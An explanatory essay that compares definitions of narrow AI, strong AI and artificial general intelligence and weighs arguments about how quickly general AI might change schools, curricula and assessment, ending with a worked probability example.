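# Narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and the question of when AI will change education

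## What narrow, general and strong AI mean

Narrow AI is software built for one task or a small set of tasks, however well it does them. Chess programs, spelling checkers and speech recognisers are uncontroversial examples. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. People disagree about whether AGI exists yet, and the disagreement intensified when companies released large language models, which learn to predict text and can then attempt many tasks their makers never built them for.

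The distinction between narrow and general AI affects how school systems should plan. Specialised tools, such as a program that marks essays or one that drills fractions, raise fairly ordinary questions about cost, staff training and whether the product works in its subject. Machines that can do most of what people do raise harder questions about what pupils still need to learn and which parts of a teacher's job remain. Which of the two to plan for depends largely on evidence and timing, and partly on vocabulary. Writers use "strong", "general" and "narrow" for several different ideas, so a school may learn nothing about one of them from a forecast about another.

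### Strong and weak AI

The phrase "strong AI" originally referred to a claim about minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people say no, although the story never says so. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they stored an outline of what normally happens in restaurants.

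Searle distinguished weak AI from strong AI. According to weak AI, the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more precisely. Searle did not object to this view. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally understands a story, and the program also explains how people understand it.

His argument against strong AI is the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which symbols come in, and they identify the symbols only by shape. The people outside regard the incoming papers as questions and the outgoing ones as answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's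 *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Most of the debate, which philosophers have not settled, is about what follows from the man's failure to understand Chinese. Defenders of the "systems reply" grant that he doesn't understand it, but say that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper does. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some critics reply that the man would then have two minds in him, his own and another that understands Chinese.

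A school can buy software before anyone settles whether a machine can understand. Searle's Chinese room gives answers indistinguishable from a Chinese speaker's, so his conclusion that it understands nothing cannot be about the quality of the answers. He accepts that his desk adding machine can calculate even though it has no mental states. Suppose the room taught Chinese, and pupils pushed their exercises under the door and got back corrections as good as a native speaker's. If Searle is right, nothing in the room understands those corrections, but that gives no reason to expect the pupils to learn less from them. A particular program without understanding may well fail when a pupil makes a strange mistake. A classroom trial can check this, but the thought experiment cannot, because it assumes that the answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. The argument would matter more to someone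 who thinks of teaching as a relationship between two minds, since on that view a mindless machine could not be a teacher however much its pupils learned.

Searle's definition of strong AI does not mention breadth, and his main example of what people were claiming for strong AI was a program that dealt only with restaurant stories. Yet in popular use "strong AI" became another name for AGI, and "weak AI" another name for narrow AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for general machine intelligence by 2005. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives a plausible reason for the change, which is that people usually assume general intelligence either requires consciousness or produces it, and so confuse the two. A sentence like "strong AI is decades away" can therefore express doubt that machines will be conscious or doubt that they will be competent, and only the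 doubt about competence is relevant to a school's plans.

### Definitions of AGI

The meaning of AGI has also changed over time. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reviews nine definitions and proposes a scale called "Levels of AGI", traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He wanted systems that rivalled the human brain in complexity and speed and could replace human intelligence in industrial or military operations. A few years later, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised the term among computer scientists with a plainer meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

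In this sense, AGI means human-level versatility, which is how most people understand the term. The definition is vague, and Morris and colleagues ask which tasks and which people it refers to. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay on a blog about AI and education, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expects consistency. By that stricter standard, a system that performs brilliantly in one setting and fails in the next would not qualify.

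Definitions of AGI now mostly leave out physical work. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that definitions lost their link to the physical world once it became clear that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This matters more for schools than for many office employers. A primary teacher spends part of the day keeping thirty children safe and settled in a room, and a system could meet the usual definition of AGI without being able to do that.

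Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Roughly, a system rates higher the further it has to generalise from what it has met, and lower the more built-in knowledge and practice it needs. Chollet argues that skill at a task shows little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can raise that skill as far as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. In people, skill at chess does indicate a general ability, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player must have learned it using an ability that also serves for many other tasks. A chess program may have acquired its skill without such an ability.

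If two programs solve quadratic equations equally well, but one learned from ten million worked examples and the other from fifty, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's measure. A maths department choosing between them might not care, and Chollet accepts that measuring skill is entirely appropriate when the system is only wanted for a task specified at the start. Measuring skill is not enough when the system has to handle situations its designers did not plan for, which are common in classrooms.

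OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gives a third, economic definition in its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that it concerns what a system does and offers something to measure. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that counting economic value seems to require the system to be in use already, which law or custom might prevent. A system could also meet this definition while people were still better at teaching, because it only has to outperform them at most work.

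OpenAI has not always repeated its definition when discussing AGI. In April 2026 its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles*, but did not define AGI. That September, OpenAI's president and the head of the chip maker Nvidia said that AGI was here. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

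These definitions can classify the same system differently. A model trained at enormous expense on most of the written record, and then able to do most office work, might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but score poorly on Chollet's measure. A small model that learned to solve unfamiliar puzzles from a handful of examples might score well on Chollet's measure without meeting the charter's definition.

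### Breadth and level of performance

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, classify AI systems on two dimensions, generality and performance. Part of the confusion comes from treating "narrow" and "general" as lower and higher points on a single scale. Generality is the range of tasks for which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how well it does them compared with people. Above the lowest performance level, those people are adults who already have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in it.

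| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through an online marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
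| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | none |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structure), Stockfish (chess) | none |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, though it may do much better on a few. Morris and colleagues say that "Competent AGI" is the level closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

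Four kinds of classroom software show how the two dimensions work, and where they get awkward.

A calculator is very narrow software, and it is better at arithmetic than any person. Musser's September 2026 article for Scientific American, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, calls pocket calculators superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at level 0 because they do not count it as AI. Their disagreement is about the meaning of "AI" rather than what a calculator can do.

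An automated essay scorer is also narrow AI. It marks essays, typically after training on ones that human markers have graded. Morris and colleagues do not list an essay scorer, but they rate the nearest tool on their list, the grammar checker Grammarly, as Expert. A scorer's level would depend on how it compares with trained markers. If its marks agreed with an experienced panel's about as closely as the median marker's do, "Competent" would be fair, but only for the task of predicting marks. Chollet warns that optimising for a single measure tends to produce shortcuts in everything that isn't measured. A scorer could match the panel by relying on length and vocabulary, and a pupil who worked this out could get a good mark by padding an essay.

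An algebra tutoring system is an example of an intelligent tutoring system, which models a subject and a student's knowledge of it in order to choose problems, hints and feedback. It is still narrow AI because it works only within algebra. Its level of performance is harder to state because it both solves equations and teaches people to solve them. It may make almost no mistakes in solving equations, but its teaching should be compared with that of skilled human tutors, and the only way to do that is to measure what students learn.

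The last example is a current general-purpose chatbot, which runs on a large language model and was not designed for teaching. It goes in the general column. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots "Emerging" because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy. That rating describes models that are now three years old. Bauschard does not think AGI has arrived but credits the newest OpenAI model with major advances in using computers, learning quickly and sustaining long chains of reasoning. Testing is needed to determine how far up the column today's chatbots belong, and Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can place a system unambiguously without a standard set of tasks, which did not exist when they wrote.

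Chatbots also blur the line between narrow and general AI. Given suitable instructions, one chatbot can mark essays, coach pupils in algebra and do arithmetic. A company can restrict the same language model to marking essays, so that a school sees a narrow tool even though the underlying model can do much more. The old planning question depended on schools being able to tell which kind of AI they were buying. That is now harder, and pupils may have the unrestricted version on their phones.

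### Whether language models are already general

*Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) argues that AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, and Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist, base their case on whether a system can do tasks its engineers did not envisage. Engineers choose a narrow system's tasks in advance and train it for them. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, for example, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. On this view, training a system on several tasks does not make it general if its engineers envisaged them all, so the algebra tutor would stay narrow however many topics its makers added.

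A language model can perform a task that its designers never considered, working from a description or a few examples in the user's request. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that a user can define "equiantonyms", their word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask for some. They consider the models general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input (text, images, sound), languages and ability to take instruction. They also acknowledge that the models of 2023 were unreliable, since they made up citations and got simple sums wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and broke down often by later standards.

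Like a chess engine, a language model trains on one specific task, in its case predicting the next word, which raises the question of why it isn't equally narrow. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that this task is special because predicting text well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that people differ, since brain damage can destroy someone's language but leave their mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

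He and Norvig are no longer alone in this view. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports on a commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, two of whom are philosophers. The four conclude that, by reasonable standards, artificial systems are now generally intelligent.

Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but also require a standard of performance. For them, a model that can attempt any mathematics problem but is not reliably correct is not yet general enough. This was a strong reply in 2023, but better models can weaken it.

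Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, raises an objection that higher scores would not answer. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. It would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. Much like Chollet, Bach judges a system by how it acquired its abilities and the resources they require. This seems a fair point about intelligence, but for a school it mainly affects the price of the service, because a pupil gets the same explanation of photosynthesis either way.

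Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, had been using OpenAI's new Astra model when Musser spoke to him. He said that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Its being able to do only what he can is an odd objection to the claim that AGI exists. Goertzel is an accomplished researcher, and a machine that could do everything he does would easily pass a test of human-level versatility, although his remark covers only the work he gave it. The lack of a creative spark is a stronger objection, but it sets a higher standard, invention, which most adults do not meet in their daily work.

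The parties disagree less about what the models do than about which property should define AGI. Breadth alone already matters a great deal to schools, whether or not it counts as AGI, because a pupil can use the same model for nearly any written assignment. Whether that model can teach unsupervised depends on its reliability. The kind of creativity Goertzel finds lacking has little bearing on either the assignments or the teaching.

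### Three degrees of effect on education

Bauschard argues that education cannot wait for agreement on the definition of AGI, because a system could undermine the assumptions schools rest on even if some philosophers did not consider it AGI. He may be right, but "effect on education" is at least as vague as "AGI", and people who predict a large effect often mean different things. It is useful to distinguish three degrees of effect.

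- **Wide use.** Many teachers or students use the tool. A survey can establish this, and it says nothing about whether anyone teaches or learns differently.
- **Changed work.** Teachers and students do their work differently because of the tool. If teachers move essay writing into the classroom because homework no longer shows who wrote it, their work has changed, even if they never open a chatbot themselves.
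- **Structural change.** The tool alters who teaches, what schools teach or how institutions award qualifications. Examples would be a school that replaced some of its teachers with software, or an exam board that abolished the take-home essay.

The degrees need not occur in that order. A government might rewrite the curriculum because AI had changed the job market, even if few classrooms used AI.

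They also don't line up with the distinction between narrow and general AI. An essay scorer that took over the marking of a national examination would bring structural change but would still be narrow AI. Morris and colleagues hold that a system counts as AGI once it has shown that it can perform the tasks, even if no one uses it. By that rule, AGI could exist for years while schools kept the same staff, subjects and exams.

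## Arguments about how quickly general AI could change education

People disagree about the adoption lag for general AI, the time between the technology existing and institutions changing because of it. Some expect decades and others a few years, though they often largely agree about what the technology can do. They disagree about how much has to happen after a capable machine arrives before schools change, and whether AI can skip any of those steps.

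### The case for a long lag

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general case for a long lag in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". By "normal" they do not mean trivial. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but they think those effects will take decades to unfold. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they put this down to the "long causal chain" between a gain in capability and its impact on society. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary of the essay, divides the chain into four steps:

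1. Invention: researchers find, say, a better way to train a model.
2. Innovation: a company turns the model into a product with a real use.
3. Adoption: people and organisations choose to use the product.
4. Diffusion: processes, organisations, laws and norms change to support it.

Schools usually have to buy a product before their teachers can use it, which adds a step between research and classroom use. Each step has its own limits on speed, so quick progress in research need not mean quick progress in classrooms. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argues that each step also needs its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, so a top mark in a physics exam is evidence only of the model's capability. Experiments measure how much a product helps people, surveys measure early use, and economic statistics measure how far organisations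 have adapted.

Narayanan compares the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor around the flow of work. A school that gives teachers a chatbot for lesson planning but keeps its timetable, class sizes and exams is at roughly the same stage as those early electrified factories.

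Narayanan also uses radiology as a warning. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. Radiology is now on course to grow for decades, and Narayanan does not attribute this to the discovery of something that radiologists do better than AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If so, people who judge by how many of a teacher's tasks a machine can do will tend to expect it to replace teachers too soon.

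Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. When interest in their essay surged in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, they told their new sympathisers that they might have misunderstood it. By the same logic, the much stronger models of 2026 do not count against their thesis, but a rapid reorganisation of schools or hospitals would. They accept that the whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

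The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. This is a reasonable objection to reading much into the first few years, because one would expect a slow start whether AI were like electricity or about to depart from that pattern.

### From a capable model to a usable product

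Narayanan distinguishes capability from reliability. A model that passes the bar exam may still be a poor lawyer, because practicing law is different from answering exam questions. A system might also answer every question on a chemistry exam but be unable to tell why a particular 14-year-old keeps getting moles wrong. Developers often discover such failures only when people use the product, and use can be slow to expand when mistakes are dangerous, which is partly why self-driving cars took decades.

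A tutoring company has the same difficulty, because it can't learn how its software handles confused nine-year-olds without letting some of them use it. But a bad hint does much less harm than a car crash, so developers can learn faster from real use. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes a system that learns this way, run by CK-12, a non-profit that provides online lessons. When a student gets a question wrong, the system chooses the hint that has worked best for earlier students who made the same mistake. CK-12 has taught more than 200 million students in 15 years, far more than any teacher could learn from.

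A general-purpose chatbot also makes much of the product step unnecessary, because a pupil can try it for both essays and French without anyone building a separate tool for each. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that companies can now deploy new capabilities instantly, whereas the internet of the 1990s reached people gradually as computers and connections got cheaper. But they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. The distinction seems right for institutions, but slow diffusion gives schools less protection than it might appear to, because a pupil needs only one evening to find out that a chatbot can write an essay.

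### Buying a tool, or finding that it has arrived

Schools traditionally acquire technology through procurement. In the ideal version that Justin Reich and Jesse Dukes described in the education magazine *Kappan* in 2025, a committee compares products, a few classes try one, and the district buys it for everyone, then trains teachers and pays for maintenance and upgrades. Real procurement is messier but still takes time, because public schools are spending public money and have to find hours for training. One Californian teacher told Reich and Dukes that she would love a day's training on ChatGPT, but her district had no substitute teachers to cover her classes.

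The delay in adopting new technology has benefits. Rich schools spent enormous amounts of money and time on interactive whiteboards, and Reich and Dukes think those schools could have helped children more by spending the money and time differently. Schools that could not afford the whiteboards avoided the mistake.

Reich and Dukes call ChatGPT an "arrival technology", meaning one that enters schools through the unplanned actions of students, teachers and vendors. They contrast it with the SMART Board, which students did not bring to school themselves. Pocket calculators, phones and Wikipedia also arrived without schools planning for them, but slowly enough for schools to adjust. By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly every American secondary school was organised around constant internet access, and most students also had a phone.

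A teacher in Oregon returned from a two-year break in 2023 and wondered why all her students had switched to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It gave them free access to GPT-4. She had received no training, policy or even a warning from a colleague about this. Even when schools do go through procurement, students may prefer something else. When a district in New York State was choosing an AI platform designed for education, it put five students on a panel, and all five said they would use ChatGPT whenever they could.

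School purchasing, then, does little to stop students from using AI on their own. It still matters for anything a school wants to do deliberately, such as giving every child the same tutor or connecting software to pupil records. Schools can also sometimes remove a technology that is already in use. Many that once allowed phones in class now lock them in pouches, and Reich and Dukes say educators should remove chatbots too if they harm learning more than they help it. This would be easier in the classroom than at home, where students do most of their homework.

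### Homework and exams before any purchase

Writing an essay at home gives a pupil practice and gives the teacher evidence of what the pupil can do. Once a machine can write the essay, only the pupils who let it do so lose the practice, but the evidence becomes unreliable for the whole class, including those who did the work themselves.

By early 2026 this problem extended beyond essays. 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* reports on Einstein, an AI agent that its developers advertise as able to attend lectures, write papers, log into a college's learning platform, take tests and join class discussions on a student's behalf. The advertisement does not show how well Einstein does these things, but once agents can do them passably, any online course that awards credit for them has a problem, whether or not the college has bought any AI.

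Einstein fits Bauschard's view that AI can undermine the assumptions behind school without being AGI. Bauschard thinks the ability to operate a computer matters more than another improvement in written answers, because it lets a system complete the work instead of only giving advice. Einstein only has to pass the course, which doesn't require it to learn efficiently from a few examples, as Chollet's definition would, or to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

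Bauschard has a strong case that AI undermines the assumption that submitted work shows what a student can do, but it is less clear that the rest of school depends on that assumption. A school can have pupils write in the room, question them about their work, or give more weight to supervised exams. The National Academies say that AI threatens the viability of take-home exams and might prompt a rethink of assessment, with more emphasis on applying knowledge to new situations. An exam board could abolish take-home essays fairly quickly because it can make that decision alone, though the change could also make schools look more traditional than before.

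### From use to different teaching

Leon Furze, an education consultant and former teacher, applies Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to schools in *GenAI is Normal Edtech* (2025). He writes that technology may be ready in a year or two, but a school system might need 10 to 20 years to work out how to use it effectively. He draws a comparison with the internet, which became publicly available in the early 1990s. As late as 2003, Furze did most of his computing at school offline. In 2019 the Australian school where he taught had a device for every pupil but still lacked a shared online classroom for the whole cohort. He estimates that many schools took over thirty years to use the internet consistently and meaningfully, and that some still do not.

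The internet's spread may be a poor guide to how quickly AI will change schools, because schools had to wait for cables, computers and cheaper connections, which most rich countries now have. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says nearly 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such figures combine people who have rebuilt their work around AI with people who tried it once. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

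Even with good connections, changing how people teach still takes work. The National Academies warn that a lack of engagement and support for teachers could be a major bottleneck. Studies of education technology often find little benefit, or even harm, when schools introduce it without much guidance for teachers. Products that require little change from teachers can avoid this bottleneck and spread more easily. Many teachers assign CK-12's lessons as homework, for example, because the software marks the answers and shows which topics students struggled with, and they can carry on teaching their classes as before.

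The economists Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, have a model that explains how AI can be almost everywhere in schools without changing them much. In simplified form, a school that adopts AI gets:

value = Λ(z) + B(I, z) − C(I)

Here z is the quality of the AI, and I is how far the school integrates it through training, policies, guidance for pupils and changes to teaching. Λ is the value of easy uses, such as planning lessons, that need no reorganisation. B is the further benefit of integration and C is its cost, including teachers' time. A school gains from adopting AI whenever Λ is positive. If the first step of integration has a higher cost than benefit, the school will go no further than the easy uses. The model fits Campos and Singleton's survey of American principals, who reported that teachers were using AI in 90% of schools by June 2025, although 76% of schools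 had no contract for an AI tutor.

The same model can also support an argument for fast change. Campos and Singleton assume that the benefits of integration grow as AI improves, so a large enough increase in z could make reorganisation worthwhile for schools that had not found it so before. A more capable system might also need less training, which would reduce C. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, hold that better capabilities will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The speed of change depends largely on which barriers matter most. Better software can save teachers time, but it cannot pass a law or persuade parents that a school should have fewer teachers. The survey also did not test the model's assumption that better AI increases the benefits of integration.

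Schools can adopt technology faster than usual in an emergency. According to Reich and Dukes, when COVID-19 closed schools, officials chose video platforms and arranged access for students within a few days. Furze's school was one of many that hurriedly introduced Google Classroom. But schools had to teach remotely during the pandemic, and they would not be forced to adopt a better AI tutor in the same way.

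### What schools do besides explain things

The strongest reasons to expect teachers to remain come from the parts of schooling other than explanation. *The use of AI in education* (Reiss, 2021) gives several of them. Reiss, a professor of science education and former schoolteacher, was responding to the historian and former headteacher Anthony Seldon, who had forecast a machine teacher for each child. Reiss agrees that personalised teaching is likely to be one of AI's main benefits, but he doubts that one-to-one teaching alone is a good model for younger pupils.

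One of Reiss's reasons concerns what students learn. Individual supervision makes sense for a doctoral student, who is working on something that almost nobody else is studying. Children in a class of ten-year-olds are mostly learning the same things, so they can learn from one another as well as from the teacher. His other reason concerns how students learn. He once spent a lot of time tutoring teenagers who were desperate to pass their maths exams, and became convinced that group discussion has a vital role alongside individual tuition.

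This is an argument against spending the whole day with a tutor, and it doesn't show that one-to-one teaching fails with young children. The National Academies cite a review of rigorous evaluations in which tutoring, one-to-one or in small groups, typically raised results by about 0.37 standard deviations, and gains tended to be larger in the earlier grades. In those programmes, though, the tutors were people and the tutoring was added to ordinary lessons. A machine tutor for part of the day would be compatible with that evidence and with Reiss's view that AI and group learning can complement each other. The National Academies share his concern that time with virtual tutors might crowd out time with teachers and classmates and leave pupils with weaker social skills.

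Motivating students is another difficulty for AI. Reiss remembers needing all his social skills to judge when to be firm, when to joke, and when to leave the subject and talk about something in his students' lives. He thinks AI might eventually manage this, but not for a very long time. He also values physical presence, particularly in a school laboratory, where someone, or conceivably a robot, can move among the students during practical work.

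Schools also look after children. Reiss mentions the cynical view that they are a fairly cheap way of minding children while both parents work. He also thinks the school closures of 2020 showed how far distance-learning technology was from replacing people. Even if an AI tutor explained everything perfectly, a seven-year-old learning at home would still need an adult there.

Reiss wrote this nearly two years before ChatGPT, when he could fairly describe AI as quite narrow, and some of his reasons are now weaker than others. A machine that can talk about anything has a better chance of joining a group discussion, or of holding a bored teenager's attention, than the software he had in mind. Young children still need someone to look after them, which explains why schools will stay open with adults in them, but those adults do not have to be subject teachers. Reiss describes Squirrel, a Chinese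 company whose students learned entirely from software and met no human teachers. A school could in principle combine such software with supervisors on lower pay. He considered the case for large numbers of teaching assistants weaker than the case for teachers, although supervision is the work that would be hardest to automate.

Reiss thought AI might have only modest effects on education for roughly a decade, until about 2031, and profound effects sometime after that. He expected teachers to remain throughout the near and medium term.

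### Curricula, qualifications and lead time

In many countries, a school cannot change what it teaches or what its certificates mean without approval from a government or exam board. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, divides the resulting delay into four parts in its curriculum reform publication *What does research say?*. Recognition lag is the time it takes to notice that a change is needed, and decision-making lag is the time it takes to agree on a plan. Implementation lag is the time before the new curriculum takes hold in classrooms, and impact lag is the further time before it has effects. According to the OECD's *Key messages*, most of the delay comes from implementation, because people have not accepted the reform, teachers are not prepared enough, or some regions and schools move more slowly than others.

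England's current curriculum reform gives an idea of how long such changes take. An official review published its final report in November 2025, according to the Commons Library's *The school curriculum in England* (2025). The Key's *Curriculum and Assessment Review* reports that the Department for Education opened a consultation on the draft curriculum on 30 November 2026. The final version should appear in spring 2027, with first teaching set for September 2028, according to the UK government's *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*. Exam courses will take longer. According to *Our response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review*, from the exam board AQA, new GCSEs, taken at 16, will start in two phases in 2029 and 2030, and the first new A-levels, taken at 18, will start in 2031. A-level courses last two years, so their first students will sit their exams in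 2033, more than seven years after the review reported.

In *Why education systems need to anticipate the AGI revolution*, Charles Fadel, the founder of the Center for Curriculum Redesign, argues that education systems should start to consider what else to teach before AGI arrives, because they take a very long time to decide on changes and carry them out. He writes that even sceptical researchers think some form of AGI is highly likely within a decade. People who argue that AI will change education slowly often leave out this need to prepare early.

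A child who starts school at 5 in 2026 will leave at 18 in 2039. If AGI arrived in 2036, that child would be 15 and would have had most of a school education. If a government agreed on a new curriculum in 2026 and first taught it in 2031, the five-year-olds who started that year would leave in 2044. England published the first final documents of its last curriculum reform in September 2013, and the next set is due about thirteen and a half years after that. If the next gap were the same length, the following set would come in late 2040, after the child who started in 2026 had left.

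A forecast that AGI is ten years away is a poor reason to ignore it when writing a curriculum, though it may justify not buying anything this year. Fadel's argument requires only a reasonable chance that AGI will arrive during the working lives of today's pupils, even if it arrives later than forecast.

A ministry that knows it is time to start still has to decide what to put in the curriculum. Fadel admits that AGI's overall impact is extremely hard to determine, and recommends fostering adaptability and self-directed learning. The OECD's *What types of challenges do countries face in addressing curriculum time lag* similarly suggests that education systems may not keep up with technology but can prepare students to adapt to change. This advice is sensible, but few curriculum writers would disagree with it, and it gives them little help with specific decisions, such as whether to cut trigonometry.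 A simpler response would be to shorten the lag between changes in technology and changes in the curriculum, for example by revising parts of the curriculum more often.

### A changed labour market

AI could also change schools by changing work, even if it were never used to teach. In an earlier case described by the National Academies, factories and offices from the late nineteenth century onward needed many more people who could read, write and calculate well enough to follow precise rules, and mass secondary schooling largely met that demand.

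They describe two ways AI might change the demand for skills this time. If AI automates more routine work, employers may want even more people with advanced degrees and good judgement, which would call for wider access to higher education. If it instead makes expert knowledge widely available, a nurse practitioner with the right tools might do work that once needed a doctor. That would favour strong basic skills, some grounding in a particular field and practical experience, something like a mixture of vocational training and a liberal arts degree. Expanding universities in expectation of the first outcome might prove a mistake under the second. The National Academies recommend humility because it has proved difficult to predict which specific skills will be needed beyond the very short run.

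Education researchers Hamilton, Wiliam and Hattie (2023) make a more alarming argument in their working paper *The Future of AI in Education*. They fear that people will have less reason to learn once machines reason better than they do. At first, AI may make experts more productive, while novices who rely on it never become experts. In the long run, the machines' advice might be so good that thinking for oneself seems pointless, and the researchers do not rule out that many people would lose the ability to read and write.

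Hamilton and colleagues outline four futures. In the first, governments ban further development of AI, which the researchers consider unlikely. In the second, governments make companies keep people in jobs that machines could do better, which the researchers call "fake work" and consider possible after 2035. In the third, governments pay everyone a basic income, possibly by 2040. In the fourth, people upgrade their brains with implants, possibly after 2045. Only the ban would clearly leave people with the same need for education as today.

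Hamilton and colleagues recommended in August 2023 that everyone work on the assumption that AGI might be only two years away. They meant this as a planning rule to apply at any given moment, so the passing of August 2025 did not refute it. They also said that yearly improvements would probably be transformative even if AGI took several decades. The rule is useful for a regulator deciding whether to prepare emergency powers. A school that followed it literally would never start a seven-year reform, because it would expect the world to change before the reform was finished.

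Their argument also depends on pupils learning mainly because knowledge is useful at work. Reiss holds that education should help people to lead flourishing lives and to help others do the same. On that view, children should still learn history even if machines are good at it. Still, many teenagers work for grades because grades lead to jobs. If they stopped expecting those jobs, teachers could struggle to motivate them long before any ministry changed the curriculum. The AI Index Report finds early signs that AI's effects on employment are falling disproportionately on the youngest workers in exposed occupations, the group that school leavers are about to join.

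A changed labour market does not entirely remove the adoption lag, because employers have to reorganise too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about businesses as much as public institutions, and if they are right, the pressure on schools from employers will also build over decades. But competition may make some firms change faster than schools, and young people can respond to what they hear about jobs before most firms have changed.

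### A worked example

The arrival of AGI and the reform of schools are separate events, but a forecast of one is easily mistaken for a forecast of the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036, with that probability divided among three periods. Suppose also that the later AGI arrives, the less likely structural change in schools is to follow by 2036, because there is less time to develop and buy products, train staff and pass laws.

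| When AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance that structural change follows by 2036 | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 2029–32 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 2033–36 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Total | 50% | | 9.5% |

Multiplying across each row gives the chance that AGI arrives in that period and leads to structural change in schools. The periods do not overlap, so adding these results gives the total, 9.5%. Someone could therefore put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 50% and the chance of structural change in schools by then at under 10%.

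Doubling every chance of arrival, to 40%, 40% and 20%, makes AGI certain by 2036 but raises the total only to 19%. Doubling the chances that change follows, to 60%, 30% and 10%, raises it by the same amount. On these numbers, being wrong by a factor of two about how readily schools change would affect the total as much as being equally wrong about AGI, yet people spend far more effort on forecasting AGI than on how schools would respond.

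The answer also depends on when AGI arrives. If AGI were certain to arrive by 2028, or had already arrived, as some people claimed in September 2026, the first row of the table would apply to everyone and the answer would be 30%. For the answer to be much higher, schools would have to reorganise faster than the table assumes, perhaps because better AI makes reorganisation more worthwhile or because a crisis forces it.

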